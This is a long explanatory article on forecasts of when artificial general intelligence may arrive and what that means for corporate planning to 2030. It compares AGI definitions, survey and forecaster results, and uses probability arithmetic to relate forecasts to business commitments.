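# AGI timelines and corporate strategy to 2030

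## The advice to plan for AGI by 2030

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds people at most or all cognitive work. Forecasters make this definition more precise in different ways, and their predicted arrival dates vary with the definition they use. Since 2024, consultants, technology executives and academics have urged companies to plan for AGI now, often using 2030 as the planning date.

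Viral Tripathi, then global chief information officer (CIO) of the software services company Ascendion, gave one of the bluntest versions of this advice. In "Boards must look to next wave of AI now", published on 24 July 2024 in Board Agenda, a magazine for company directors, Tripathi told CIOs to put an "AGI 2030" strategy at the core of their preparations. Tripathi used the definition of AGI given by OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman, "AI systems that are generally smarter than humans", and called AGI's arrival a question of when, not if.

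### The "AGI 2030" strategy

Tripathi's main demand was that companies stop tinkering with their existing systems and prepare to rebuild them from the ground up. He goes further in a related statement, published in the trade magazine Intelligent CXO as *Corporates must roll out ‘AGI 2030’ strategies now, says Global CIO*, which calls for a roadmap with wholesale changes in every part of a company's operations. The magazine also reports his view that CIOs who try to fit AGI into existing processes will fail.

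The practical steps Tripathi recommends are more modest than a complete rebuild. Companies should treat research and development as a central concern, even if they make neither drugs nor advanced technology. They should open "AI studios", in-house research groups that simulate how language processing, computer vision and other techniques might work together inside the firm, and build ties with universities to get early news and recruits. Ethics and safety committees should start writing rules for AGI with help from academics and ethicists, which Tripathi expects to reassure investors and staff. Companies should also hire neuroscientists, cognitive behaviourists, ethicists and business analysts, not just engineers. Tripathi does not explain how a company gets from a studio and a committee to a complete rebuild, or what a system fit for AGI would look like.

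Tripathi's reasons came mostly from the recent past. Generative AI had surprised CIOs, and within six months boards were rushing through plans meant to take three or five years. Tripathi added that 73% of business leaders felt their firms lacked the time, resources and expertise for generative AI, and that failed AI projects might cost up to $2 trillion worldwide by 2026, but named no source for either figure. The first figure, if accurate, shows that many firms were unready for generative AI, but it has no bearing on when the next technology will arrive. The second could equally be a reason to avoid sweeping rebuilds. Tripathi gave no probability that AGI would exist by 2030 and no reason for choosing that year over 2028 or 2040.

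Tripathi's employer, Ascendion, also stood to gain from the advice. In a press release sixteen days before the article, Ascendion (2024) described itself as a leading provider of "AI-first software engineering services", which is roughly what a company following the advice would need to buy. The article's byline disclosed the connection, and Board Agenda's profile page, *Viral Tripathi*, credits him with helping to carve Ascendion out as a business. This doesn't make the advice wrong, but it is a reason to ask for better evidence than the article offered. Tripathi has since become CIO of another company, C1, according to Soumoshree Mukherjee's write-up of a podcast interview.

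Better-known advisers also tell companies to plan for AGI. The research firm Forrester, in *Are We Ready To Talk AGI Yet?*, calls AGI inevitable and wants leaders to start planning today, but advises clients to leave superintelligence alone as "pure speculation". Axios' *The 4 ways that AI could play out* (2026) urges every chief executive to plan for outcomes ranging from superintelligence in 2027 to a political movement to shut AI down. *Four Scenarios for AI in 2030* (Snyder, 2026), from the Wharton School, describes several possible trajectories for business leaders.

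Others reject the advice, for nearly opposite reasons. The consultancy BCG argues that leaders "cannot really prepare for true AGI" because it would wipe out the value of knowledge work and no strategy could help. BCG says they should instead plan for AI that stays strong at some tasks and weak at others. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, in AI as Normal Technology's *AGI is not a milestone*, expect a declaration of AGI to change so little at first that it has no implications for business plans, because new technology takes decades to spread through an economy. Gartner's *5 Ways AGI Could Unfold* covers five views of AGI, as imminent, impossible, unpredictable, irrelevant or a guiding vision, and suggests what companies should watch for under each.

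### Dates as probabilities

For planning, "AGI by 2030" is more useful as a question about odds than as a claim that is true or false. Forecasters use "timeline" to mean a forecast of when a stated AI milestone will arrive, and the best timelines give a probability for each date.

*Broad Timelines*, a paper by the philosopher Toby Ord published by Forethought in March 2026, shows how much uncertainty a single forecast year can leave out. Ord's main example is Daniel Kokotajlo, who helped write the scenario *AI 2027* and is a leading proponent of early dates. At the time, Kokotajlo thought 2028 was the most likely year for AI to become at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, but gave only a 27% chance that this would happen by then. The median date was 2030. Kokotajlo also gave a 10% chance that such AI would arrive within about a year and a 10% chance that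 it would take more than 25 years. A journalist could accurately report this forecast as "2028", "2030" or "possibly after 2050".

Most published forecasts quote the median, the date by which the forecaster thinks the milestone has a 50% chance of arriving. Ord observes that the public tends to treat a named year as a deadline and to complain if nothing has happened by then. Ord's own median for AI powerful enough to double the rate of scientific and technological progress is 2038, with an 80% interval from 3 to 100 years away.

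The spread of a forecast matters more to a planner than its midpoint. Ord divides Kokotajlo's forecast by American presidential terms and gets 28% for the current term, 35% for the next, 13% for the one after that and 24% for everything later. The next term is the most likely, but a government that planned only for it would ignore 65% of the probability.

Some median forecasts also depend on a condition that headlines omit. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the experts' median year for a demanding version of AGI is 2050, assuming it arrives before 2100. The median expert gives that assumption an 80% chance of being true. Without it, the chance of this version of AGI by 2050 falls from 50% to roughly 40%.

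### The annual hazard

To compare a forecast with a plan, it helps to convert it into an annual hazard: the chance that an event happens in a given year if it has not happened before. If the hazard is a constant h, the chance that the event has happened within n years is

1 − (1 − h)ⁿ

Suppose AGI has a 10% chance of arriving each year if it hasn't arrived already. The chance that it doesn't arrive is 0.9 over one year, 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 over two, and about 0.66 over four. Counting from December 2026, that gives about a 34% chance of AGI by the end of 2030. The median arrival date is in the middle of 2033, because 0.9ⁿ falls to one half after about six and a half years.

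The forecast with a median of 2033 also gives a one-in-three chance that AGI arrives during a corporate plan that runs to 2030. A board that looks only at the median might leave AGI to its next plan, but few boards would leave out a one-in-three risk of a factory fire or of losing their largest customer. For the median to fall at the end of 2030, the chance of AGI arriving in a given year, if it had not already arrived, would have to be about 16%.

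The same arithmetic applies to flood insurance. FEMA, the American disaster agency, warns in *What Are Flood Maps?* that a "100-year flood" has a 1% chance of happening in any year, rather than coming once every 100 years. Over 30 years, the length of many mortgages, that means a 26% chance of at least one such flood. The owner's risk depends on the length of the loan as well as the rarity of the flood.

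The table below gives the chance that AGI arrives during commitments of different lengths. The hazards are illustrations and nobody's forecast.

| Commitment | 5% a year | 10% a year | 20% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-year software licence | 5% | 10% | 20% |
| Four-year strategic plan | 19% | 34% | 59% |
| Ten-year lease | 40% | 65% | 89% |
| Twenty-year building | 64% | 88% | 99% |
| Median wait for AGI | 13.5 years | 6.6 years | 3.1 years |

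Real hazards change over time. Tom Davidson, who in 2021 built a forecast of AGI on this kind of model, treated each calendar year as a trial with the same unknown chance of success. Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022) explains that a forecaster who does not know that chance should lower the estimate as failures accumulate. Under one of Davidson's settings, an estimate of 1 in 100 falls to 1 in 200 after 100 years without success. Growing effort has the opposite effect. Davidson also tried counting every 1% increase in the computing power behind the largest AI system as a trial, so that a year of fast growth contains many trials. This raised the central estimate of AGI by 2036 from 4% to 15%. Both numbers are now out of date, but the gap between them shows how much a forecast depends on what the forecaster thinks drives progress.

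In Kokotajlo's early 2026 forecast, the chance of AGI arriving in a given year, if it has not arrived already, rises and then falls. Ord's figures for presidential terms imply a chance of roughly 11% a year in the current term, 15% in the next, and 10% in the one after. A flat 10% a year is therefore a fair teaching example, though somewhat lower overall than this prominent forecaster's estimates.

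### Planning horizon and decision lifetime

The comparison also depends on the company's planning horizon, which is the period that its strategy, budget or risk assessment covers. No rule fixes its length. The IFRS Foundation's *IFRS S1 General Requirements for Disclosure of Sustainability-related Financial Information*, a reporting standard unrelated to AI, requires companies to explain what they mean by short, medium and long term and how those terms relate to the horizons they use for strategic decisions. It allows these definitions to differ with an industry's investment cycles, business cycles and plans for allocating capital.

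A company's planning horizon can be a misleading guide to its exposure to a distant event, because companies routinely make promises that outlast their plans. The exposure depends on the decision lifetime, meaning how long a particular commitment binds the company. The term comes from research on adapting to climate change. *Rethinking adaptation for a 4°C world* (Stafford Smith, Horrocks and colleagues, 2011) defines it as lead time, from first considering a decision to carrying it out, plus consequence time, the period over which its effects play out. A farmer choosing which existing variety of wheat to sow can choose again next year, but breeding a new variety takes years before anyone plants it. A house is built quickly and stands for decades, while a suburb is slow to plan and almost impossible to move. The paper concludes that short-lived decisions can generally wait until the change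 is felt, whereas long-lived ones have to allow for the risk now, whether the length comes from the lead time or from the consequences.

Applying the rule to AGI separates decisions that a single "2030 strategy" would lump together. If a company with a four-year plan signs a ten-year lease on an office for its analysts, a hazard of 10% a year implies a 65% chance that AGI arrives before the lease ends. The same company can renew a one-year software licence with little regard for 2030, since it will know more at the next renewal. The rule fits AGI less well than it fits the climate. Sea level and average temperature are moving in a known direction, and engineers can estimate a minimum change with some confidence. AGI might come suddenly or not for decades, so a long commitment has to be tolerable in both cases. The hazard also measures the arrival of AGI anywhere in the world, which may happen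 years before it affects a given firm's costs or customers.

Tripathi's list includes decisions that are easy to reverse and others that are not. A board can set up an ethics committee and disband it a month later without a view on whether AGI will arrive by 2030. The date matters most for Tripathi's largest demand, rebuilding every core system, which takes years and binds the company for years afterwards. If AGI arrives halfway through, the company may have rebuilt around the wrong technology. If it doesn't arrive until 2050, the company will have paid for the rebuild decades too early.

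## What counts as AGI, and how the definition moves the date

Two forecasters who agree about how fast AI is improving can still give dates for AGI that are decades apart if one defines AGI as a system that can do AI research and the other defines it as machines that can do every job.

### The main tests

The best-known definition of AGI, from OpenAI's charter, is "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* points out that this combines broad ability with enough autonomy to work without a person directing every action. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a report by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) from the research organisation RAND, notes that the definition leaves open which work counts and how much is "most". The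 definition also sets no limit on cost.

The largest survey of AI researchers used two stricter definitions. For *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues surveyed 2,778 researchers in October 2023. They asked some about "high-level machine intelligence", which exists when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". They asked others about "full automation of labor", which exists when someone could build machines to do any occupation better and more cheaply than people. They told both groups to ignore work in which being human is an advantage, such as jury service, and to consider feasibility, not adoption.

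The forecasting platform Metaculus uses four conditions, reproduced in Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised*, a copy of the question on another forecasting site. A single system must:

- pass a two-hour Turing test, in text, images and audio, against judges who are trying to expose it as a machine
- assemble a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari, given instructions and suitable robot hardware
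- average at least 90% on a broad question-and-answer test, with no subject below 75%
- solve at least 90% of a set of interview-level programming problems with its first answer.

80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* criticises this test as both too strict and too loose. Robotics lags behind other AI, so the model car task could delay the date until long after AI can do remote jobs. But the test doesn't require long projects or new scientific ideas, so a system could pass and still be unable to do most remote work.

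The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, run by the Forecasting Research Institute, uses a more commercial test. The system must be on sale and cost no more than five times the equivalent human labour to run. It must also outperform a professional at the 90th percentile of 2025 performance on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in each mainly non-physical occupation. The panel forecasts when more than half its members will agree that such a system exists. A footnote to the results instead describes the milestone as a commercial system that beats top human performance on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks, and does not mention cost.

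The AI Futures Project, which published *AI 2027*, separates AI research from other work. Its *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) sets the threshold for a "Superhuman AI Researcher" at roughly the point where a company would rather rely on automated researchers alone than on the world's best human researchers without AI. "Top-Expert-Dominating AI" must be better than top human experts at virtually all tasks and able to automate all white-collar work.

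BCG has one of the most demanding definitions of AGI. It requires "virtuoso-level" competence across the full breadth of human cognitive ability, along with rapid absorption of the unwritten knowledge inside most organisations. BCG uses "superintelligence" as a synonym. Forrester describes four stages of AGI, beginning with software that can carry out multiday tasks in one domain under supervision. Only the last stage, "superintelligent AGI", resembles BCG's definition. This difference in definitions explains much of the apparent conflict between the two firms' advice, since neither wants clients to plan around superintelligence.

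### One survey, two dates

The definition can change the forecast date by decades. In the 2023 survey, the combined forecast gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2047, but a 50% chance of full automation of labor only by 2116.

An occupation is a bundle of tasks, so machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people can also do every occupation. The forecast date for automating every occupation should therefore be the same as the date for every task, or earlier. The gap between the two dates also exceeded 60 years in the 2016 and 2022 surveys, and Grace and colleagues write that they do not know what accounts for it.

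They point to two differences between the questions. Respondents were told to assume that science would continue without major disruption only in the question about high-level machine intelligence. A respondent who feared a war or a collapse in research might therefore give a later date for full automation, though this seems unlikely to add 69 years. The question about full automation also came after respondents had given dates for truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers, and had named an occupation they expected to be among the last automated. Thinking about particular jobs may have brought to mind obstacles that the phrase "every task" did not.

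In the 2024 preprint of the paper, Grace, Stewart and colleagues add two possible misreadings. Respondents may have considered physical work only when asked about occupations, or they may have forecast adoption despite being told not to. The survey answers count against physical work as the main reason. When asked for an occupation likely to be among the last automated, respondents most often named occupations in computer and mathematical work, followed by the sciences. The adoption explanation is more plausible because even professional analysts have read the question that way. Sarma and colleagues describe full automation of labor as requiring economic deployment, which the question explicitly excluded.

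Respondents may also have read "every task" loosely. They expected AI to need 27 years to solve a long-standing mathematical problem such as a Millennium Prize problem, but only 24 years to do every task better than people, which would include solving that problem.

Even with the definition fixed, forecasts varied with the form of the question. Respondents who named the year by which high-level machine intelligence had a 50% chance of arriving put it 17 years away, while the probabilities others gave for set years implied 34 years.

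In *Forecasting Transformative AI*, Gruetzemacher, Paradice and Lee (2019) asked people at three AI conferences in 2018 when AI would be able to automate a given share of the tasks that people are paid to do. The median forecast gave even odds of reaching 90% in 25 years and 99% in 50, so raising the threshold by nine percentage points doubled the forecast time.

### Capability, deployment and transformation

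Sarma and colleagues separate three stages that forecasters often treat as one. "Capability existence" begins when a system first has the ability, probably inside the company that built it. "Operational deployment" begins when widely used products or workflows include the ability. "Societal transformation" begins when AI measurably affects productivity, jobs, national security or international relations on a large scale. A computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on jobs until 2045 could therefore both be right.

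The table applies these stages to the definitions and adds transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the economy as much as the industrial revolution did.

| Test | Standard | Physical work | Cost limit | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's charter | Humans, at most valuable work | Unclear | None | Capability |
| High-level machine intelligence | Human workers, at every task | Included | Below human cost | Capability |
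| Full automation of labor | Human workers, in every occupation | Included | Below human cost | Capability |
| Metaculus | Four set tests | One model car | None | Capability, shown in public |
| Longitudinal Expert AI Panel | 90th-percentile professional | Excluded | Five times human cost | Capability, on sale |
| Superhuman AI Researcher | World's best AI researchers | Excluded | None stated | Capability |
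| Top-Expert-Dominating AI | Top experts, at virtually all tasks | Excluded | None stated | Capability |
| BCG's "virtuoso" standard | Best human at everything cognitive | Excluded | None | Capability |
| Transformative AI | Change in the economy | Not specified | None | Transformation |

Nearly every AGI date is therefore an estimate of when a capability will exist. The expert panel's test comes closest to measuring deployment because it requires that customers be able to buy the system, but a system could pass even if hardly anyone had bought it. A company that wants to know when its competitors' costs will fall also needs a forecast of how quickly firms will adopt the technology once it exists.

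### Hard cases

Today's AI comes close to being a system that can prove open theorems but cannot learn a job over several months. According to The Hornet, a chief executive's newsletter, OpenAI announced in September 2026 that an internal model had proved that the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow, whose behaviour is the subject of one of the seven Millennium Prize problems, can break down. But BCG observes that language models generally do not update themselves while they work. They can look things up in documents and stored notes, but it is unresolved whether they can build up reliable unwritten knowledge from experience, as employees do.

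AI is very strong at some tasks and weak at others that people find no harder, an unevenness researchers call jaggedness. BCG gives the example of software engineering, where AI has become extremely good at writing code while engineers have moved towards designing systems, weighing trade-offs between stakeholders and taking responsibility for the result. BCG suspects that jaggedness is inherent in how language models learn, in which case more computing power would not remove it.

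The theorem-proving system would fail the tests for high-level machine intelligence and for BCG's AGI, since both cover work that people learn over months. It might pass the Metaculus test if it could also build the car, because the longest conversation in that test lasts two hours. The expert panel's test is harder to apply. It allows a system to fail at up to a tenth of the tasks in each occupation, even if those tasks are the main reason employers hire people for the job. The result therefore depends on whether the work that takes months to learn falls within that tenth.

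Definitions of AGI also differ on cost. Suppose a system does all remote work better than top experts, but at fifty times the wage. It would count as Top-Expert-Dominating AI, which has no stated cost limit. It would be too expensive to pass the expert panel's test or the test for high-level machine intelligence, and it would fail the Metaculus test because it has no robot. If its running cost then halved every year, it would come within the panel's limit after about 3.3 years and match human wages after about 5.6. The cost limit alone could move the date of "AGI" by more than the length of a four-year plan. Few firms would replace their accountants at fifty times the wage, though some might pay that much for a scarce expert.

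Governments might also keep a capable system off the market. BCG describes two partial examples from June 2026. The US government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models, then reversed the order. The White House also asked OpenAI to restrict GPT-5.6 before its launch, and OpenAI at first released the flagship version to only about 20 government-vetted partners. A fully restricted AGI would satisfy any definition based on capability alone but fail the expert panel's requirement that the system be commercially available. The Metaculus question could not resolve until someone publicly described the system. Under a partial restriction, a firm might be unable to buy a system that its foreign competitor already uses.

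### The claims that AGI has arrived

In September 2026 two prominent executives said that AGI had arrived or was arriving. One was OpenAI president Greg Brockman, who told reporters at the launch of the GPT-6 Astra model on 3 September that it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era". *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (Siegler, 2026) quotes a report that Brockman also called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" and, when asked whether OpenAI was formally declaring it, a "mission concept or spiritual concept". Days earlier, OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman had reportedly called AGI "an irrelevant marketing term" at best, according to Hindustan Times' *GPT-6 Astra*.

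OpenAI's published results do not show that Astra meets the charter's definition. Business Standard lists scores of 72.6% on a test of operating a computer, 59.3% on realistic office tasks and 41.4% on automating workflows with several steps. These scores do not compare Astra with human workers, so they cannot show whether it outperforms people at most valuable work, but the workflow score is weak evidence that it does. On ARC-AGI-3, in which a system must work out the rules of unfamiliar games, Astra scored 99.9% when it could keep its reasoning from one move to the next, and 62.7% under the standard conditions, which erase that reasoning. The test's organisers said that the result was not proof of AGI, because the games, unlike the real world, are closed and rule-bound.

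Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, declared a few days after the launch that AGI had arrived. It was his second such declaration of the year. TechSpot's *Jensen Huang declares AGI has arrived, again, and again he's selling GPUs* stresses that Nvidia profits from demand for the chips that train and run AI. Huang made the first declaration in March, when the podcaster Lex Fridman asked him about an AI that could start and run a technology company worth more than $1 billion. Huang said that this was possible now, but added that Fridman had not said the company must last. *"We've achieved AGI," says Nvidia CEO, but his own examples suggest otherwise* (Jacobs, 2026) reports that Huang also put the odds of 100,000 AI agents building Nvidia at "zero percent".

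Some researchers think AGI arrived well before Astra. Musser's *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent* describes an argument by Google's Blaise Agüera y Arcas that generality and level of intelligence are separate. A pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models were barely articulate but could attempt almost anything people put into words. On this view, those early models were already AGI. Joscha Bach, who helped pioneer AGI research, disagrees because he thinks a truly intelligent system should not need to read the whole internet first.

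The vague definition of AGI matters in business when money depends on it. OpenAI's earlier agreement with Microsoft included a trigger tied to AGI, but Siegler points out that the two companies could not agree on what AGI was. Brockman said in September that the trigger no longer applied. A company that writes "when AGI arrives" into a contract or strategic plan invites the same dispute.

### Which tasks, at what cost and reliability

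A company can avoid the dispute by asking which of its own tasks AI can do, at what cost and how reliably. The answer may not depend on the most advanced model. The Hornet reports that, in its author's client work, the most powerful models are often "expensive overkill for most corporate tasks".

The cost has to include checking. Suppose that an employee does a task for w dollars. An AI system attempts it for c dollars, a reviewer checks the result for k dollars, and the employee redoes the work whenever the system fails. If the system succeeds with probability p and the reviewer catches every failure, AI saves money when

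c + k < p × w

Suppose a report costs $100 to write by hand, and an AI system can write it for $5. If checking each report costs $20 and one in five has to be rewritten by hand, the average cost falls to $45. If the AI still costs $5 but checking costs $60 and half the reports have to be rewritten, the average rises to $115, and the company should keep writing them by hand.

Reliability matters even more when tasks form a chain. A system that succeeds 80% of the time at each of five steps completes the whole chain only 33% of the time, if the failures are independent and nobody corrects them. At 99% a step, it succeeds 95% of the time. The research group METR accounts for reliability by reporting the length of software task that a model can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes an expert. The Forecasting Research Institute noted that a preview of Anthropic's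 Mythos model reached three hours and six minutes at 80% success in May 2026. A software firm that can tolerate one failure in five could start from that figure, but a firm that needs 99% success would have to run trials on its own code.

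## What experts and forecasters expect at the end of 2026

Economists, published AI researchers, heads of AI companies and specialist forecasters have given dates for AGI, or something close to it, since the end of 2024. Some expect AI to take over AI research in 2027 and to surpass the best human experts soon afterwards. A standing panel of experts gives only about a 40% chance that a milestone easier in several respects will be reached by 2050.

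### The expert panel

The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel includes AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers, economists and "superforecasters", who have outstanding records at predicting political and economic events. In the panel's eighth survey, from 20 April to 11 May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked members how likely it is that more than half the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and in what year they expect this if it happens. The survey used the commercial test for AGI described earlier.

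The median expert put the chance that AGI will arrive before 2100 at 80%. Assuming it does, the median expert gave a 25% chance of it arriving by 2039, 50% by 2050 and 75% by 2065. Superforecasters also gave 80%, with a slightly earlier median year of 2047.

A company needs the chances without the assumption, which come from a multiplication:

P(AGI by a given year) = P(AGI before 2100) × P(AGI by that year, if before 2100)

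For the experts this gives 0.8 × 0.25, or about 20%, by 2039, and 0.8 × 0.5, or about 40%, by 2050. Both results are rough, because the 80% and the 2050 are medians of separate answers and may come from different people. Imagine a panel of three:

| Member | AGI before 2100 | By 2050, if before 2100 | By 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 95% | 90% | 86% |
| B | 80% | 20% | 16% |
| C | 30% | 50% | 15% |

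The medians of the two middle columns are 80% and 50%, which multiply to 40%, but the median member gives AGI by 2050 a 16% chance. Multiplying the medians would give the correct figure if the members most confident that AGI will come also expected it soonest. That seems likely on the real panel, so 40% is probably close, but confirming it would require the individual answers.

The panel's published results give no figure for 2030. If the 20% were spread evenly over the years to 2039, the chance of AGI arriving in any given year, if it had not already arrived, would be about 1.6%, and the chance of AGI by the end of 2030 would be about 7%. The same calculation gives a yearly chance of about 2.6% in the 2040s. If the yearly chance is already rising before 2039, the panel's implied chance for 2030 is somewhat below 7%.

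The panel expects AI to have a major effect on society well before it expects AGI. Members rated AI on the Technological Richter Scale, which the statistician Nate Silver devised to rank technologies by their effect on society. For 2040, experts gave an average chance of 35% that AI will rank with electricity, 24% that it will rank with agriculture and 11% that it will rank with the rise of humans. The last two add up to 35%, well above the median 20% chance of AGI by 2039. Part of the difference may arise because a few very confident members can pull an average above the median. Some members also seem to think AI could remake society without passing the panel's test for AGI. Among the 264 experts and superforecasters who answered in both 2025 and 2026, AI's expected rank rose over nine months by 0.39 of a level for superforecasters and 0.20 for experts.

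As the AGI question is worded, members forecast what the panel will agree on, which may differ from what is true. A majority could take years to accept a system that meets the definition, or could accept one that falls short. But this wording gives the question a definite way of being settled, which few questions about AGI have.

An earlier use of this format led to a mistake. In the panel's first wave, members read descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030 and estimated what percentage of the panel would eventually pick each one as the best match. The experts' average answer for rapid progress was 23%, which the Forecasting Research Institute at first presented as a 23% chance of rapid progress. But an expected share of votes is not a probability. A pollster who expects a candidate to win 55% of the vote may be almost certain that the candidate will win. After critics,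 including the blogger titotal, pointed out the error, the institute corrected its report and its announcement, *Introducing LEAP*. Titotal then published a full analysis of the error. The AGI question avoids this error by asking directly for the probability that a majority will agree.

The panel has since covered other subjects. *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (Wave 9) covered catastrophes, cybercrime and government restrictions on AI models, and *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* (Wave 10) covered benefits. The AGI forecast therefore predates the autumn's run of mathematical results and the November evidence that led several individual forecasters to revise their dates.

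### Surveys of AI researchers

The research group AI Impacts has followed up the 2023 survey that put high-level machine intelligence in 2047. It ran the new round in December 2024 and published it in September 2026, according to *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian financial news site Portfolio. AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses of researchers who had published at six leading venues in 2023. It received 2,052 replies, a response rate of 10%, and analysed 1,580 after removing replies from people it had invited by mistake.

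The combined forecast gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2042, compared with 2061 in the first round in 2016. It gave the same chance of every occupation being automated by 2098. The gap between the forecasts for tasks (high-level machine intelligence) and occupations has narrowed, but it is still 56 years and remains unexplained.

These answers were more than 18 months old when they were published and are now two years old. AI Impacts also thinks the sample probably contains too few researchers from the leading AI companies, which publish less and less at the venues the survey drew on. The survey is good evidence of what academic AI researchers believed at the end of 2024. Their forecast date for high-level machine intelligence moved 12 years earlier between the 2022 and 2023 rounds and another five years earlier in the following round, so they might well give an even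 earlier date today.

People who doubt that AGI is near often cite another survey, which the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, published in 2025. In it, 76% of respondents thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. The question was about a method rather than a date, so a researcher could answer "very unlikely" and still expect someone to find the missing idea by 2029. Respondents may also have disagreed over whether "current approaches" meant only larger versions of the same language models or included training methods that laboratories were already trying out. The result is evidence against forecasts that rely only on more computing power, but much weaker evidence against forecasts that expect AI to help find new methods.

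### Metaculus

In February 2026, Metaculus forecasters gave AGI, under a four-part definition, a 25% chance of arriving by 2029 and a 50% chance by 2033, according to 80,000 Hours. Nearly 2,000 people had contributed to the forecast. Interpolating between the two dates gives a roughly 30% chance by the end of 2030.

In 2020 the median forecast for AGI was about 50 years away, and it has since shortened. But over the year to February 2026, the dates by which the forecast gives a 25% and a 50% chance of AGI both moved two years later, while many commentators were saying that timelines were steadily shrinking.

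### Company leaders

The heads of the three best-known AI laboratories give earlier dates than either survey, though mostly for different milestones. At the World Economic Forum in Davos in January 2026, Anthropic chief executive Dario Amodei projected that AI was six to 12 months from handling most software engineering from start to finish, according to Observer's *Revisiting the AGI Timeline* (2026). That projection runs to January 2027 and covers only one occupation, in which results are unusually easy to check.

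Amodei also said in Davos that AGI was likely within a few years, possibly by 2027, according to TechBullion's *AGI Predictions Have Compressed from 2060 to 2033 in Six Years* (2026). The article also reports that Demis Hassabis, who heads Google DeepMind, sees about a 50% chance of AGI by 2030. TechBullion is a weak source for exact figures, since it misreports the 2023 survey's median as 2040. If the Hassabis figure is right, his is the only one of these statements that gives a probability for AGI itself.

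In October 2025, OpenAI's Sam Altman called March 2028 an "internal goal" for an automated AI researcher and added, "We may totally fail at this goal", as quoted in Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity*. A goal shows where a company is directing its money and staff, but a chief executive can set one without thinking it more likely than not to be met. A consultant who tells a board that "OpenAI expects AGI in 2028" is therefore misreporting Altman's goal for an automated AI researcher as a forecast of AGI.

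### Individual forecasters in November 2026

On 5 November 2026 METR published an estimate that AI development at Anthropic was running about twice as fast as in earlier years, mostly because AI was helping with the work. Several well-known forecasters changed their forecast dates within days. The AI Futures Project now expects a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows down.

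The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel was one of the more prominent doubters of very early dates. Earlier in 2026, Patel would have put superintelligence "at least the better part of a decade" away. In an essay of 13 November, *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026), Patel estimates that AI will match the best human AI researchers in a couple of years, and possibly a couple of months. Patel expects AI at least as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030, and thinks 2027 is plausible. Much of the change came from watching AI go from unreliable arithmetic to a Millennium Prize problem within three years. Patel argues that AI research resembles the kind of mathematics AI does best, because laboratories can measure whether a new method works and care little about the theory behind it.

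Patel doesn't think present models can do most office work. In a follow-up on 24 November, *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (Patel, 2026), Patel responded to a reader who uses AI at work and objected that it showed no sign of such abilities. Patel agreed that today's models learn poorly on the job and that this limits their usefulness. Patel's forecast depends on what automated researchers could build next.

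Paul Christiano gives one of the most alarming near-term forecasts. He helped invent the training method behind modern chatbots, later led safety work at the US government's AI institute, and now runs the Alignment Research Center and sits on the OpenAI Foundation's board. In an interview published on 16 November as *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), he spoke in a personal capacity and gave about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if developers do not slow down. That condition may not hold, since governments or companies might impose a pause. A remark in his Hinton Lectures may be more useful for a four-year plan. BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026) reports his view that, if progress since 2018 is any guide, the world could in four years have billions of AI systems that outperform the best humans at everything.

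Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the widely read AI newsletter thezvi, thinks the change of mood has gone slightly too far. On 18 November, he wrote there that the chance of a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 was below 50%, "but not so far under 50%". If nobody slows down, he would be surprised, though not shocked, to see nothing close to one by the end of 2028. Another issue, *AI #194*, recommends preparing both for upheaval in 2027 and for reaching 2029 with life looking mostly normal.

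Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, remains much less convinced. In a discussion with Daniel Kokotajlo on 27 November, *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Erdil gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion, a burst of progress driven by AI improving AI, will produce systems more competent than any human expert before 2029. Kokotajlo put it above 50%. Erdil's median for full automation is 2040. If the two milestones are treated as one, Erdil's answers imply that, in each year it has not yet happened, the chance is about 10% until the end of 2028 and about 4% from then to 2040. On this view, the explosion is more likely in the next two years than in any later two, because it either happens soon or gives way to slower progress. Erdil's forecast is comparatively late, but the 20% chance still falls within the period of a plan that ends in 2030.

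The table compares the forecasts. The last column gives a figure only for forecasts that include one or set a limit on it.

| Forecaster | Date | Milestone | Forecast | Chance by end of 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert panel, experts | Apr–May 2026 | Panel agrees AGI exists | About 20% by 2039, 40% by 2050 | Below 20% |
| AI Impacts survey | Dec 2024 | Every task, better and cheaper | 50% by 2042 | Below 50% |
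| Metaculus | Feb 2026 | Four set tests | 25% by 2029, 50% by 2033 | 25–50% |
| Amodei | Jan 2026 | AGI | Within a few years | Not stated |
| Hassabis | Early 2026 | AGI | 50% by 2030 | About 50% |
| Altman | Oct 2025 | Automated AI researcher | Goal of March 2028 | Not stated |
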